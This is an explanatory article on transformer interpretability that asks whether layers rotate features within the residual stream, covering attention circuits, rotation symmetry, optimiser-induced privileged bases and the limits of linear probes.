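# Do transformers rotate features into subspaces where they can be read? Residual stream geometry and the evidence

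## The residual stream and what it means to rotate a feature

A transformer is the type of neural network behind most large language models. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. It then scores every token in its vocabulary by how likely that token is to come next. Along the way, the layers compute many properties of the text, such as whether a noun is plural or whom a pronoun refers to, which the vectors must carry. A central question in interpretability, the field that tries to explain how trained networks compute their outputs, is where and in what form the vectors store this information.

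In one common geometric explanation, a transformer holds information in one part of a high-dimensional space and then rotates it into another part, where a later layer or the output can use it. But people use the word "rotate" for several different claims, and some of them involve no rotation in the mathematical sense. Telling them apart requires a little of the transformer's arithmetic.

### A running sum

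Each layer of a transformer contains attention heads, which carry information from one token position to another, and a feed-forward layer, which works on each position separately. Heads and feed-forward layers all do the same thing with their results: they add them to a running vector at each token position. Researchers call this vector the residual stream. After $L$ layers, the stream at position $i$ is

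$$x_i^{L} = x_i^{0} + \sum_{l=1}^{L}\Big(\sum_{h} \text{head}_i^{\,l,h} + \text{FFN}_i^{\,l}\Big)$$

where $x_i^0$ is the token's starting vector (its embedding), $h$ runs over the heads of a layer, and FFN is the feed-forward layer's output. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel. It does no computing of its own, and layers affect one another only through it.

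Because the residual stream is a sum, whatever a component adds stays in place unless a later component cancels it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components do this. They found neurons whose output weights point nearly opposite to their input weights, and heads that mostly attend to their own position and write back a negative version of what is there. They suspected that components do this because the stream is short of space. A feed-forward layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway up a 50-layer model, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the dimensions by about 100 to 1.

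### Reading and writing

The words "read" and "write" stand for matrix multiplications. Take one attention head, and write $x_i$ for the stream at position $i$, as a column of $d$ numbers. The head has four weight matrices. Three of them produce a query, a key and a value from the stream:

$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_j = W_K x_j, \qquad v_j = W_V x_j$$

The match between the query at position $i$ and the key at each position $j$, up to and including $i$, decides how much weight position $j$ gets. The fourth matrix, $W_O$, turns the weighted average of the values into a vector that the head can add to the stream:

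$$a_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_\text{head}}}\right), \qquad \text{head}_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j$$

The softmax turns the raw scores into positive weights that add up to one, and $d_\text{head}$ is the length of the query and key vectors.

Queries and keys only ever appear multiplied together, and so do values and the output matrix. The four matrices therefore collapse into two products, $W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$ and $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$:

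$$q_i \cdot k_j = x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j, \qquad \text{head}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j$$

The QK matrix determines which tokens the head attends to. The OV matrix determines what the head copies from them and where in the stream it writes the copy. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives the same decomposition in a notation that covers the whole network.

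These matrices are narrow. In GPT-2 small, the stream has 768 dimensions and each head works with 64. So $W_V$ responds to at most 64 independent directions in the stream, and anything at right angles to all of them produces a value of zero. All combinations of those directions form the subspace that the head reads from. Everything the head adds to the stream is a combination of the 64 columns of $W_O$, which span the subspace it writes to. Since queries, keys and values have separate matrices, each head reads from three subspaces and writes to one. Loftus, Ripa and Troitskii (2024), in the course notes *Formulation*, stress that the subspaces of the QK and OV products are fixed once training ends. The text changes only what the subspaces contain and which positions get weight.

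A feed-forward layer is simpler to write down:

$$\text{FFN}(x) = W_\text{out}\, g(W_\text{in}\, x) = \sum_u g(w^\text{in}_u \cdot x)\; w^\text{out}_u$$

Each neuron $u$ takes the dot product of the residual stream with one direction, $w^\text{in}_u$, applies a nonlinear function $g$, multiplies a second direction, $w^\text{out}_u$, by the result, and adds this to the stream.

The last step is the unembedding, or readout, a fixed matrix $W_U$ with one row per vocabulary token. The token scores are $W_U x^L$, so a token scores highly when the final stream points along its row. Because the stream is a sum and the readout is linear, the scores are also a sum. Ferrando and colleagues use this to measure how much each head and feed-forward layer contributes directly to a prediction.

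All of these equations leave out layer normalisation, a step that rescales the stream to a standard size before each component reads it. Elhage and colleagues show that most of this step can be folded into the neighbouring weights, leaving a single scaling factor that varies from one token position to the next.

### Features, directions and rotations

Here, a feature is a property of the input or of the model's own computation that activations (the numbers inside the network) encode, such as plurality or the count of characters so far. Many researchers work on the assumption that a feature corresponds to a direction (a unit vector along which its value varies) or to a small subspace, and that the contributions of different features add up. This assumption is called the linear representation hypothesis, and it remains unproven. Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025), in *Visualizing LLM Latent Space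 Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, write the sum as $\sum_i x_i e_i$, where $e_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $x_i$ is its strength.

To find a feature's direction, researchers often train a linear probe, a linear classifier or regression that takes activations as input and predicts the property the feature represents. Another method takes less compute because it requires no training. It subtracts the mean activation over examples that lack the property from the mean over examples that have it. The result, scaled to length 1, is the difference-in-means direction.

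To compare two directions, they take the cosine similarity:

$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they stand at right angles, and −1 when they are opposed.

A rotation is an orthogonal linear map, a matrix $R$ with $R^\top R = I$. (Strictly, this definition also includes reflections, which the fitting methods in this literature generally allow.) Because $(Ra)\cdot(Rb) = a \cdot b$ for any two vectors, a rotation preserves lengths and angles, so it cannot strengthen a signal or reduce the overlap between two features. A single head's OV matrix cannot be a rotation of the whole stream. In the GPT-2 example, it sends at least 704 of the 768 dimensions to zero, though it might act much like a rotation on the few it keeps.

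Most current models do contain one set of true rotations, but these have little to do with rotating features in the residual stream. *RoFormer* (Su, Lu and colleagues, 2021) introduced rotary position embedding, which encodes a token's position with a rotation matrix. Inside each head, it splits the query and key into pairs of coordinates and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. When the head multiplies a query at position $m$ with a key at position $n$, the two rotations partly cancel, so position affects the product only through the offset $m - n$. The vectors keep their length throughout, as *Higher-Dimensional Rotary Position Embedding* (2026) notes. These rotations are part of the design and the same for every text. They act on temporary vectors within the head, and the rotated vectors never enter the residual stream.

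### Adding and turning in two dimensions

In a residual stream with only two dimensions, the average activation at some layer might be (2, 1) over plural nouns and (1, 1) over singular nouns. The difference is (1, 0), so grammatical number shows up only on the first axis. A component that reads the first axis receives an input that is 1 higher, on average, for plural nouns than for singular nouns.

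Suppose a later layer adds (0, 3) for plural nouns and nothing for singular ones. The averages are now (2, 4) and (1, 1), and their difference is (1, 3). Its cosine with the old difference is $1/\sqrt{10}$, or 0.316, so the angle between them is about 72 degrees. Someone who compared the differences at the two layers would report that the plurality direction had rotated by 72 degrees. But the layer only added a new component and left the old one intact, so the old reader still gets its signal of 1. The difference has also grown to a length of 3.16.

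A true rotation by the same angle takes (1, 0) to (0.316, 0.949). The length stays at 1, and the old reader's signal falls to 0.316.

| | Difference between the classes | Length | Cosine with the original | Signal on the first axis | Signal on the second axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| After adding | (1, 3) | 3.16 | 0.316 | 1 | 3 |
| After rotating | (0.316, 0.949) | 1 | 0.316 | 0.316 | 0.949 |

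The cosine is the same in both cases, but we can tell them apart by the length or by the signal on the first axis. The distinction matters because much of the evidence about rotation in transformers consists of cosines between layers.

Since components can only add to the stream, a layer also has to perform a rotation by adding. In this example it would have to write a class difference of (−0.684, 0.949), which cancels about two thirds of the old component and adds the new one. Real layers may well do something in between, adding a lot and erasing a little, so the two lower rows of the table are better seen as ends of a range. Normalisation can also weaken the old signal. If the stream as a whole grows, every component that reads it after rescaling gets a weaker version of that signal, even though the raw stream still holds it in full. The rescaling shrinks all the old contents by the same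 factor, so the angles between them don't change.

The last column also shows why "accessible" means little unless we name the reader. A component that reads only the second axis gets nothing from the original difference but gets a clear signal after either change, so the information has become accessible to that component. It was already accessible to a component that reads the first axis, and the rotation makes it less so. The reader may be a head with its query, key and value matrices, a neuron with its input weights, the readout, or a probe that a researcher has trained. A probe is the most flexible of these because training can point it anywhere in the stream. A successful probe shows that the information is present in linear form, but not whether any part of the model reads along that direction. Failure at the readout is just as easy to over-interpret, since the next head may be able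 to read content that the readout misses at a middle layer.

### Four claims under one word

**Frame rotation** is the claim that the same concept lies along different directions at different layers of one model. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, makes this claim for 17 concepts in 29 models. Henry computes the difference-in-means direction separately at every layer, then takes the cosine between the directions at the start and end of a stretch of layers. Because the estimates are separate, he uses "rotation" to mean "the difference between adjacent readings rather than an observed motion". In this loose form, the claim predicts low cosines between distant layers, and probes that work less well the further they are moved from the layer where they were trained. Plain addition can also produce the low cosines, as the example shows.

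A stricter version of the rotation claim is that the frame itself turns. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (Oskin, 2026), a single-author preprint on 12-layer models the size of GPT-2 small, uses "frame" for the choice of coordinate axes in the part of the stream where the model does its intermediate work. If the frame turns, one shared rotation should carry all the concepts from one layer to the next and preserve the angles between them. The same rotation should also work for concepts that weren't used to fit it. This prediction is much easier to falsify than a prediction of low cosine similarity, and more informative if it holds.

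In **relocation**, a head copies content from the subspace it reads into a different subspace that it writes to. The copy need not preserve lengths or angles. The best-known case comes from the two-layer models that Elhage and colleagues analyzed. A head in the first layer attends to the previous token and copies that token's identity to the current position, so the stream there holds information about both tokens. The original stays at the previous position. If a head relocates content this way, disabling it should remove the copy and leave the source intact, and a later component should be able to use the copy only if its reading weights overlap with the directions of the head's $W_O$.

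**Alignment inside the QK product** lets a head compare two quantities that may lie along unrelated directions in the stream. The head's query matrix maps one quantity, and its key matrix the other, into the head's own small space, where equal values line up and give a high score. In the same two-layer models, a second-layer head compares the current token with the "previous token" identities copied into earlier positions, and so finds the position just after the last occurrence of the current token. It then copies the token at that position, which lets the model continue a sequence that has appeared once before. Elhage and colleagues call such heads induction heads.

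Here a rotation can be quite literal. Suppose the model represents position $p$ as the point $(\cos \omega p, \sin \omega p)$ on a circle, with $\omega$ a fixed frequency. If $W_{QK}$ rotates these two dimensions by an angle $\omega\delta$, the score between positions $p_i$ and $p_j$ comes to

$$x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j = \cos\big(\omega\,(p_j + \delta - p_i)\big)$$

which peaks when $p_j$ lies $\delta$ places before $p_i$. With $\delta = 1$ the head prefers the previous token. Alignment thus predicts a particular pattern of attention, strongest at a match or at a fixed offset from one, and a structure in the QK weights that accounts for it. It predicts no change in the stream. Both quantities stay exactly where they were, and the only thing the head adds is what its OV matrix copies from the position it has picked out.

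**Turning onto the readout** concerns the last layers. The readout has one direction per vocabulary token, and Oskin calls content "off-axis" when it is at right angles to these directions and so has no effect on the prediction. (With some 50,000 tokens and 768 dimensions, hardly any direction can be at right angles to all of them, so this is a matter of degree.) If intermediate content is largely off-axis, late layers could bring the answer onto the readout in two ways. They could rotate the accumulated content onto it. In that case the stream should keep roughly the same length, the content should disappear from its old directions as it appears in the new ones, and a rotation fitted between the earlier and later states should account for most of the later state. Alternatively, late layers could write a new vector along the readout and leave the older content in place, which would make the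 stream longer. Both processes can produce the same final vector, so, as Oskin points out, no method that only decodes the state can tell them apart.

A model could do any one of these things without the others. For example, attention heads could move content even if each concept kept the same direction from the first layer to the last. Frames could also rotate steadily while the model still produced the answer by addition. Evidence for one claim is therefore not evidence for the others.

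### Where the idea comes from

The idea that transformers rotate features into readable subspaces has no single source. The closest is the 2021 framework by Elhage and colleagues, most of whom worked at the AI company Anthropic. They studied toy models with at most two layers and no feed-forward layers. The picture of components reading from and writing to subspaces of a shared stream comes from that work, as does the now standard use of the QK and OV matrices. They claimed little novelty for the mathematics and traced the additive design to two older kinds of neural network, highway networks and LSTMs.

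Rotation plays only a small part in their account. They remark that one could rotate the whole stream, together with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, without changing the model's behaviour. They also use the circle of positions above to explain how a head can attend to a relative position. They do not claim that layers rotate features until something can read them, though it is easy to assume this when one thinks of information as sitting in a subspace and each component as having its own. Oskin calls this idea the natural reading of a change of basis, but argues against rotation onto the readout.

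## What the transformer's architecture allows and forbids

"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" (2021) notes that one can rotate the whole residual stream without changing a model's behaviour. This affects how to interpret almost every measurement of directions in a transformer, because it determines which comparisons between directions are meaningful. It does not reduce how much a layer must write to rotate features within one model, which we can calculate.

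### Rotating everything at once

Take any rotation $R$ of the stream's $d$ dimensions and change the weights as follows:

$$x^0 \to R\,x^0, \qquad W_\text{read} \to W_\text{read} R^\top, \qquad W_\text{write} \to R\, W_\text{write}, \qquad W_U \to W_U R^\top$$

Here $W_\text{read}$ stands for every matrix that takes the stream as input ($W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_\text{in}$), and $W_\text{write}$ for every matrix that adds to it ($W_O$ and $W_\text{out}$). Any constant vector that a component adds to the stream needs the same rotation as $W_\text{write}$.

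When a text runs through the changed model, the stream starts as $Rx$ instead of $x$. The first component computes $W_\text{read} R^\top R x = W_\text{read}\, x$, as it did before, so its queries, keys, values and neuron activations are the same. Its output $u$ enters the stream as $Ru$, and the sum is $Rx + Ru = R(x + u)$. The stream is still a rotated copy of the original, so the next component also gets its old input, as does every later component. At the end, $W_U R^\top R x^L = W_U x^L$, so every token gets its old score.

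For a stream of 768 dimensions, choosing $R$ means choosing 294,528 numbers, none of which affects what the model does. Physicists call this kind of redundancy gauge invariance, and *Transformer models are gauge invariant* (van Nierop, 2024) makes the comparison explicit.

The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) describes a further freedom within each attention head. One can apply an invertible matrix to a head's queries and compensate in its keys, or do the same with its values and output weights. These changes cancel in the QK and OV products, so they don't affect directions in the residual stream.

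### Normalisation

Without normalisation, any invertible matrix would do in place of $R$, as long as the reading matrices undid it. Normalisation narrows the choice to rotations. RMSNorm, the variant in the Llama models, divides the stream by its length (up to a constant). Rotations preserve length, so

$$\text{RMSNorm}(Rx) = \frac{Rx}{\|Rx\|} = R\,\frac{x}{\|x\|} = R\;\text{RMSNorm}(x)$$

and it makes no difference whether one rotates before or after normalising. A matrix that stretches some directions more than others changes the length by an amount that depends on $x$, so no fixed matrix can undo its effect afterwards.

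Two details do single out particular directions. Both kinds of normalisation usually multiply each coordinate by a learned gain, and LayerNorm, the variant in GPT-2, first subtracts the mean of all the coordinates. Subtracting the mean removes the stream's component along the all-ones direction $(1, 1, \dots, 1)$. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento et al., 2024) shows how to move both steps into neighbouring weights. The gains form a diagonal matrix applied just before a reading matrix, so the two can be multiplied together. The mean subtraction can be replaced by applying the matrix $M = I - \tfrac{1}{d}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$ to the embedding and to every writing matrix. Nothing then writes along the all-ones direction, so the mean is already zero and LayerNorm becomes RMSNorm, to which the argument above applies.

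Anyone who compares a feature's direction with a component's reading weights should first fold the normalization gains into those weights. In a LayerNorm model, two directions that differ only along the all-ones direction also have the same effect on every component that reads them.

### Why every layer shares the same rotation

Could each layer have a rotation of its own? The skip connection, the path that carries the stream past a layer so that the layer's output can be added to it, rules this out. Write one layer as $x^{l+1} = x^l + f_l(x^l)$, and suppose the stream is in frame $R_l$ below the layer and in frame $R_{l+1}$ above it. The state above should then be $R_{l+1}x^l + R_{l+1}f_l(x^l)$. Changing the layer's writing weights takes care of the second term. But the skip path delivers $R_l x^l$, and the only way to correct that is to put a matrix on the path itself:

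$$R_{l+1} R_l^\top$$

A standard transformer has no such matrix. The matrix is unnecessary only if $R_{l+1} = R_l$, and if that holds at every layer, the whole network shares one rotation.

Two compression methods do insert a rotation matrix on the skip path. Ashkboos and colleagues wanted to rotate a model so that its least useful directions lined up with single coordinates, which they could then delete. They planned to use one rotation throughout but found that the signals at different blocks "were not aligned", so they chose a rotation for each block from the principal components of its activations (the directions along which the activations vary most). The extra matrices add some computation because they cannot be merged with other weights. The method still removed up to 25% of the parameters of Llama-2 70B while keeping 99% of its accuracy on tasks presented without examples. *ProcrustesGPT*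 (Grishina, Gorbunov and Rakhuba, 2025) instead chooses each layer's rotation to make its weights fit a compact matrix format, and it adds the same kind of matrix to the skip path.

Principal components are ordered by variance, so a layer that adds one large new vector can reorder them without changing any older feature. The misaligned blocks are therefore not enough to show that transformers rotate their features.

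The same $R$ applies at every layer, so the cosine between two directions in the same model doesn't depend on $R$: $\cos(Ra, Rb) = \cos(a, b)$, even if $a$ comes from layer 3 and $b$ from layer 20. The low cosines that Henry measured between layers therefore can't result from the choice of coordinates. The network must produce them, whether by rotating old content or by adding to it.

### Comparing separately trained models

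Two models trained from different random starting weights (different "seeds") share no skip path, so each can end up in its own frame. The cosine between a direction in one and a direction in the other is meaningless until someone aligns the frames. If the frames are unrelated, even perfectly matching features will have cosines near zero, typically about $1/\sqrt{768} = 0.036$ in magnitude for a residual stream as wide as GPT-2 small's.

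In the preprint *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, independent researcher McCann (2026) tested this on a two-layer toy model that tracks brackets and on nine seeds of Pythia-70m, a small language model with a 512-dimensional residual stream. He used sparse autoencoders, which are small networks with an encoder that turns an activation into a short list of active features and a decoder that rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of those features' directions. He trained one on the first seed and applied it to the others. He then used activations from the same batch of text to fit a single rotation between each pair of models, and applied the autoencoder again with the rotation. The rotation came from a Procrustes fit, which has an exact solution and finds the rotation that brings one set of activations closest to the other in the least-squares sense.

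| Pythia-70m, range across positions in the stack | Before rotation | After rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained by the reconstruction | −2.11 to 0.75 | 0.85 to 0.99 |
| Mean correlation of each feature's firing across seeds | 0.009 to 0.075 | 0.252 to 0.437 |
| Share of features with a correlation above 0.5 | 0 to 8% | 15 to 51% |

A negative value in the top row means that the autoencoder did worse than always guessing the average activation. A single rotation corrects this almost completely. It restores the firing patterns much less well, and at most about half of the features then fire on similar tokens in both models.

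The firing patterns are stronger evidence than the reconstruction, because reconstruction is an easy test to pass. On the toy model, McCann also fed the autoencoder random noise with the same mean and covariance as real activations, and it explained 94% to 98% of the noise's variance. A rotation could therefore restore good reconstruction just by aligning the directions of high variance, even if the individual features didn't match.

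Two of McCann's results are hard to reconcile. The fitted rotations look random, with an average distance from "no rotation" of 31.99, compared with 32.00 for a random rotation in 512 dimensions. Yet when he trains a separate autoencoder on each seed, the decoder directions match across seeds with a mean cosine of 0.91 to 0.93, without being aligned first. After a random rotation, the best match among some 4,000 directions should have a cosine of only about 0.2. McCann argues that the decoders agree while the encoders read from a rotated frame, but a random rotation should move the decoder directions too. The autoencoders might have started from the same random weights and kept much of them, which would produce matches regardless of what the models had learned.

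The practical warning still holds. McCann took difference-in-means directions for sentiment, names and the size of numbers from one Pythia seed and added them to the activations of the others. These directions disturbed the other models' outputs 1.8 to 10 times as much as those of the model they came from. Even two checkpoints of a single training run can be out of alignment. In one comparison, at layer 3 between steps 3,000 and 143,000, the autoencoder's explained variance fell from 0.91 to −0.86, and a fitted rotation brought it back to 0.73.

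### Favoured coordinates

In trained models, some coordinates of the residual stream have values up to 20 times larger than those of any other coordinate, though none should stand out if the stream has no built-in axes. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) looked for the cause in a 200-million-parameter model. It measured the kurtosis of each activation vector, a statistic that grows when a few coordinates are much larger than the rest. Features that point in random directions should give a kurtosis of 3. The model's was far higher, and randomly rotating its activations brought it down to almost exactly 3.

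They then ruled out LayerNorm as the cause, because large coordinates persisted when they replaced it with a version of RMSNorm that has no preferred axes. To check whether rounding errors made some coordinates more useful than others, they rotated all the trained model's weights, as in the derivation above. The loss barely changed, so the symmetry holds in a real network despite rounding. Models trained with random rotations built in also learned equally well. That left Adam, the optimiser used to train most language models, as the remaining candidate, though they stressed that they hadn't proved it was the cause.

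Plain gradient descent moves the weights in proportion to the gradient, and the gradient rotates along with the weights. *An Isometric Stochastic Optimizer* (2023) notes that two transformers that differ only by a rotation of the stream will therefore give identical outputs at every step of training if they see the same data in the same order. Adam breaks this because it sets each weight's step size using a running average of that weight's squared gradient, and squaring coordinates before a rotation gives a different result from squaring them after. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, showed the same effect for changes of basis inside attention heads. Under Adam, two models that started out equivalent diverged at the first step, and their QK products differed by 56% by the end of training.

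Later experiments considerably strengthened the evidence that Adam causes the outliers. In *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, Caples and Neuhaus trained the same 12-million-parameter model with Adam and with gradient descent plus momentum, until both reached the same loss. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) passed 100 with Adam and stayed around 0 without it, although Adam needed about 16 times fewer steps. In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) found a kurtosis of 140 with Adam and about 3 with gradient descent in GPT-2 models, but their gradient-descent model was also the worst at predicting text. Their better evidence is a modified Adam that rotates the gradients before computing step sizes. Together with a change to the softmax, it reduced kurtosis from 1,657 to 3.1 with no loss of performance. In *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features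 in Neural Network Training* (2024), making Adam's step sizes less adaptive was enough to shrink the outliers.

The axes may still help Adam learn. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) reports that Adam does worse after a rotation of the entire weight space. But such a rotation mixes weights from different layers, which goes far beyond rotating the residual stream, and narrower rotations did less harm.

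Layers can still be compared, since a trained model computes the same function in any frame, but these points affect what one should compare. Kaul and colleagues found that the same coordinates are large whatever the text, so whole activation vectors from two layers can have a high cosine similarity just because they share these coordinates. Subtracting one class's average activation from the other's cancels any part that is the same for both classes.

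### What a rotation costs

To replace $x$ with $Rx$ by addition, a layer has to write

$$u = Rx - x = (R - I)\,x$$

If the rotation turns $x$ by an angle $\theta$, the length of this write follows from expanding the square:

$$\|u\|^2 = 2\|x\|^2 - 2\,x \cdot Rx = 2\|x\|^2(1 - \cos\theta), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \|u\| = 2\sin(\theta/2)\,\|x\|$$

The write's cosine with $x$ is $-\sin(\theta/2)$, so it points partly against $x$. Adding a perpendicular vector can turn $x$ by the same angle, but that vector must be $\tan\theta$ times as long as $x$.

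| Turn | Length of a rotating write, relative to $x$ | Its cosine with $x$ | Length of a right-angled addition | Stream length after the addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 0.17 | −0.09 | 0.18 | 1.02 |
| 29° | 0.50 | −0.25 | 0.55 | 1.14 |
| 60° | 1.00 | −0.50 | 1.73 | 2.00 |
| 90° | 1.41 | −0.71 | impossible | – |

A layer that writes a vector half as long as the stream can rotate the stream by at most 29 degrees. To rotate the whole stream by 90 degrees in one step, the layer would have to write a vector 41% longer than the stream. Rotating a single feature takes a much smaller write, because $x$ is then only the part of the stream that holds that feature. At small angles the two kinds of write are nearly identical, so they are hard to tell apart one layer at a time.

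Attention heads are more limited. When a head attends to its own position with weight $a$, it changes $x$ to $(I + a W_{OV})\,x$. In GPT-2 small, $W_{OV}$ sends at least 704 dimensions to zero. The head leaves those dimensions unchanged, so it can rotate at most 64. Every rotation breaks down into rotations within separate two-dimensional planes, so one head can rotate at most 32 planes.

To rotate content, the head also needs exactly the right attention weight. Suppose $I + aW_{OV}$ is a rotation by 90 degrees in some plane when $a = 1$. At $a = 0.5$, the head would turn content in that plane by only 45 degrees and shrink it to 71% of its length. Normalisation causes a similar problem because the head reads a rescaled stream but writes to the raw one, so a write that is the right size for one token will be too large or too small for another.

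When a head reads from another token, it adds $a_{ij} W_{OV}\, x_j$ to the destination's state $x_i$. This brings in content from position $j$ but doesn't rotate $x_i$, because a rotation would require adding a vector made from $x_i$ itself. Much of a head's attention goes to other tokens. In GPT-2 Medium, Kaul and colleagues found that the first token alone receives 52% of it.

Feed-forward layers have more capacity for rotation. They always read from their own position, and although their neurons are nonlinear, two can be combined into a linear channel because $g(z) - g(-z) = z$ for the activation functions ReLU and GELU. Rotating all 768 dimensions takes 768 such channels, or 1,536 neurons. Each layer of GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons, so a feed-forward layer could rotate the entire normalised stream using half of them.

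## How rotation bears on claims of linear representation

A feed-forward layer has enough neurons to rotate the whole residual stream, but doing so might not help the model. If features lie along directions, a rotation changes those directions without making any feature easier to find for a probe that has access to the entire stream. Rotation can only help a component that reads the stream with weights that are already fixed. The linear representation hypothesis is compatible with features changing direction, but many methods built on it are not.

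### Versions of the hypothesis

In its simplest version, the linear representation hypothesis holds that a network represents each feature as one direction in activation space. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, distinguish a strong form, in which every feature has such a direction, from a weak form, in which some features do. Researchers have found counterexamples to the strong form, but the weak form is almost impossible to refute, because one can always reply that a counterexample isn't one of the features it covers.

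A broader version allows a feature to take up several dimensions. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, write the activation at layer $l$ for a text $t$ as

$$x_l(t) = \sum_i V_i\, f_i(t)$$

where $f_i(t)$ is a short list of numbers that gives the feature's value, and the columns of the matrix $V_i$ span the feature's subspace. The subspaces are nearly at right angles to one another, and there can be far more features than dimensions as long as few are active at once. If every $f_i$ is a single number, this becomes the one-direction version.

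*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) gives the most formal version, which concerns the model's output. The model computes a final vector $\lambda$ from a context, and the readout has a vector $\gamma(y)$ for each word $y$. The probability of $y$ is proportional to $\exp(\lambda \cdot \gamma(y))$. The paper defines a concept by pairs of words that differ only in that concept, such as king and queen or man and woman. If the differences $\gamma(\text{queen}) - \gamma(\text{king})$ and $\gamma(\text{woman}) - \gamma(\text{man})$ are parallel, the concept has an output direction $\bar\gamma$. Park and colleagues prove that this direction also works as a probe, meaning that the log-odds of "queen" over "king" are proportional to $\lambda \cdot \bar\gamma$. Adding a second direction, $\bar\lambda$, to the context vector raises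 the odds of "queen" over "king" without affecting concepts that can vary independently, such as capitalisation.

None of these versions relates one layer to another. Engels and colleagues define their sum separately for each layer, and Park and colleagues do not address intermediate layers. A concept could therefore have a different direction at each of twelve layers, all perpendicular to one another, and still satisfy every version. Lee and colleagues propose that every claim of linear representation name the model, the location within it, the feature and the data.

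Several common practices need a concept's direction to stay the same across layers. Researchers add one steering vector (a direction meant to push the model's behaviour one way) at several layers, remove one direction from every layer, or apply a probe from one layer to others. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, object that such transfers rely on the two layers' vectors having the same number of dimensions, when their coordinates may not correspond. This objection is weaker within a single residual stream, because the skip connection gives all layers a shared coordinate system. Directions from different layers can therefore be compared, but researchers still have to check that the concept lies along the same direction at both layers. Adding a steering vector at just one layer doesn't require this, since the skip connection carries the vector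 to later layers.

### Why rotation cannot help a free probe

Suppose a layer replaces every activation $h$ with $Mh$, where $M$ is any invertible matrix. A probe with weights $w$ used to give each example the score $w^\top h$. Replace its weights with $w' = M^{-\top} w$, the inverse transpose of $M$ times $w$. The new score is

$$w'^\top (Mh) = w^\top M^{-1} M h = w^\top h$$

Every example keeps its old score, so the probe makes the same predictions. Conversely, any probe $w'$ on the new activations has a counterpart $M^\top w'$ on the old ones with the same scores. The best linear probe is therefore equally accurate before and after the change. If the layer also adds a constant vector, the probe's bias can absorb it. If $M$ isn't invertible, the best probe may be less accurate after the change but can't be more accurate.

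When an invertible matrix $M$ is applied to the activations, a difference-in-means vector $v$ becomes $Mv$, while a linear probe $w$ becomes $M^{-\top}w$. If $M$ is a rotation, $M^{-\top} = M$, so the probe rotates with the activations and keeps its length. This holds even if training penalizes the probe's length. Other invertible matrices can change the two vectors differently, although people often treat them as interchangeable. For example, if $M$ doubles the first axis and both vectors start as (1, 1), the difference-in-means vector becomes (2, 1) and the probe becomes (0.5, 1).

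The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes a related theorem that, under certain conditions, a linear property holds either in all models with the same output distribution or in none of them. We would expect this if the representations of such models differ only by an invertible linear map.

A rise in probe accuracy between two layers must therefore come from something other than rotation. Either the model applied a nonlinear operation, or attention brought in information from another token. (A probe can also succeed by accident: given at least as many dimensions as training examples, it can usually fit any labels, so only its accuracy on new examples counts.)

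Rotation can change how strongly a component with fixed weights reads a feature. Suppose a head in GPT-2 small reads 64 of the stream's 768 dimensions, all with equal strength. A feature in a random direction has, on average, one twelfth of its squared length in that subspace, so the head receives a signal about 29% as long as the feature's vector. Rotating the feature fully into the subspace would make the signal about 3.5 times stronger. But the subspace still has only 64 dimensions, so a rotation of the stream that moves one direction into it must move another out.

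Rotation preserves the overlaps between feature vectors, so it can't reduce the noise that each feature adds to the readings of others. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes linear representation, in which activations are sums of feature vectors, from linear accessibility, in which a linear decoder can recover the features. The paper proves that nonlinear decoders can recover more from such sums than linear decoders can.

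### What needs a nonlinearity

The exclusive-or of two binary features, XOR, is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Let the activation be $h = (a, b)$, and suppose a linear probe with score $s(a,b) = w_1 a + w_2 b + c$ is positive when XOR is 1 and not otherwise. Then

$$s(0,1) + s(1,0) > 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad s(0,0) + s(1,1) \le 0$$

But both sums equal $w_1 + w_2 + 2c$, so no such probe exists. Rotating the activations can't help, because any probe that worked on the rotated activations could be converted into one that worked on the originals. There is no difference-in-means direction either, since both classes average to (0.5, 0.5) if all four cases are equally common, which makes the difference zero.

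One neuron can solve the problem. Its output, $\text{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$, is 1 only when both features are 1. If the neuron writes this value along a third axis, the activation becomes $(a, b, ab)$, and the linear probe $a + b - 2ab$ equals XOR. The old features stay in place, so this is an additive write that makes a new property linearly readable.

Lee and colleagues describe experiments on a transformer trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes could tell black pieces from white ones with only 62% to 75% accuracy, but probes for whether a piece belonged to the player about to move reached 99% at the fourth layer. A piece's colour is the XOR of whose piece it is and whose turn it is, so a model can store ownership and turn linearly without making colour linearly readable.

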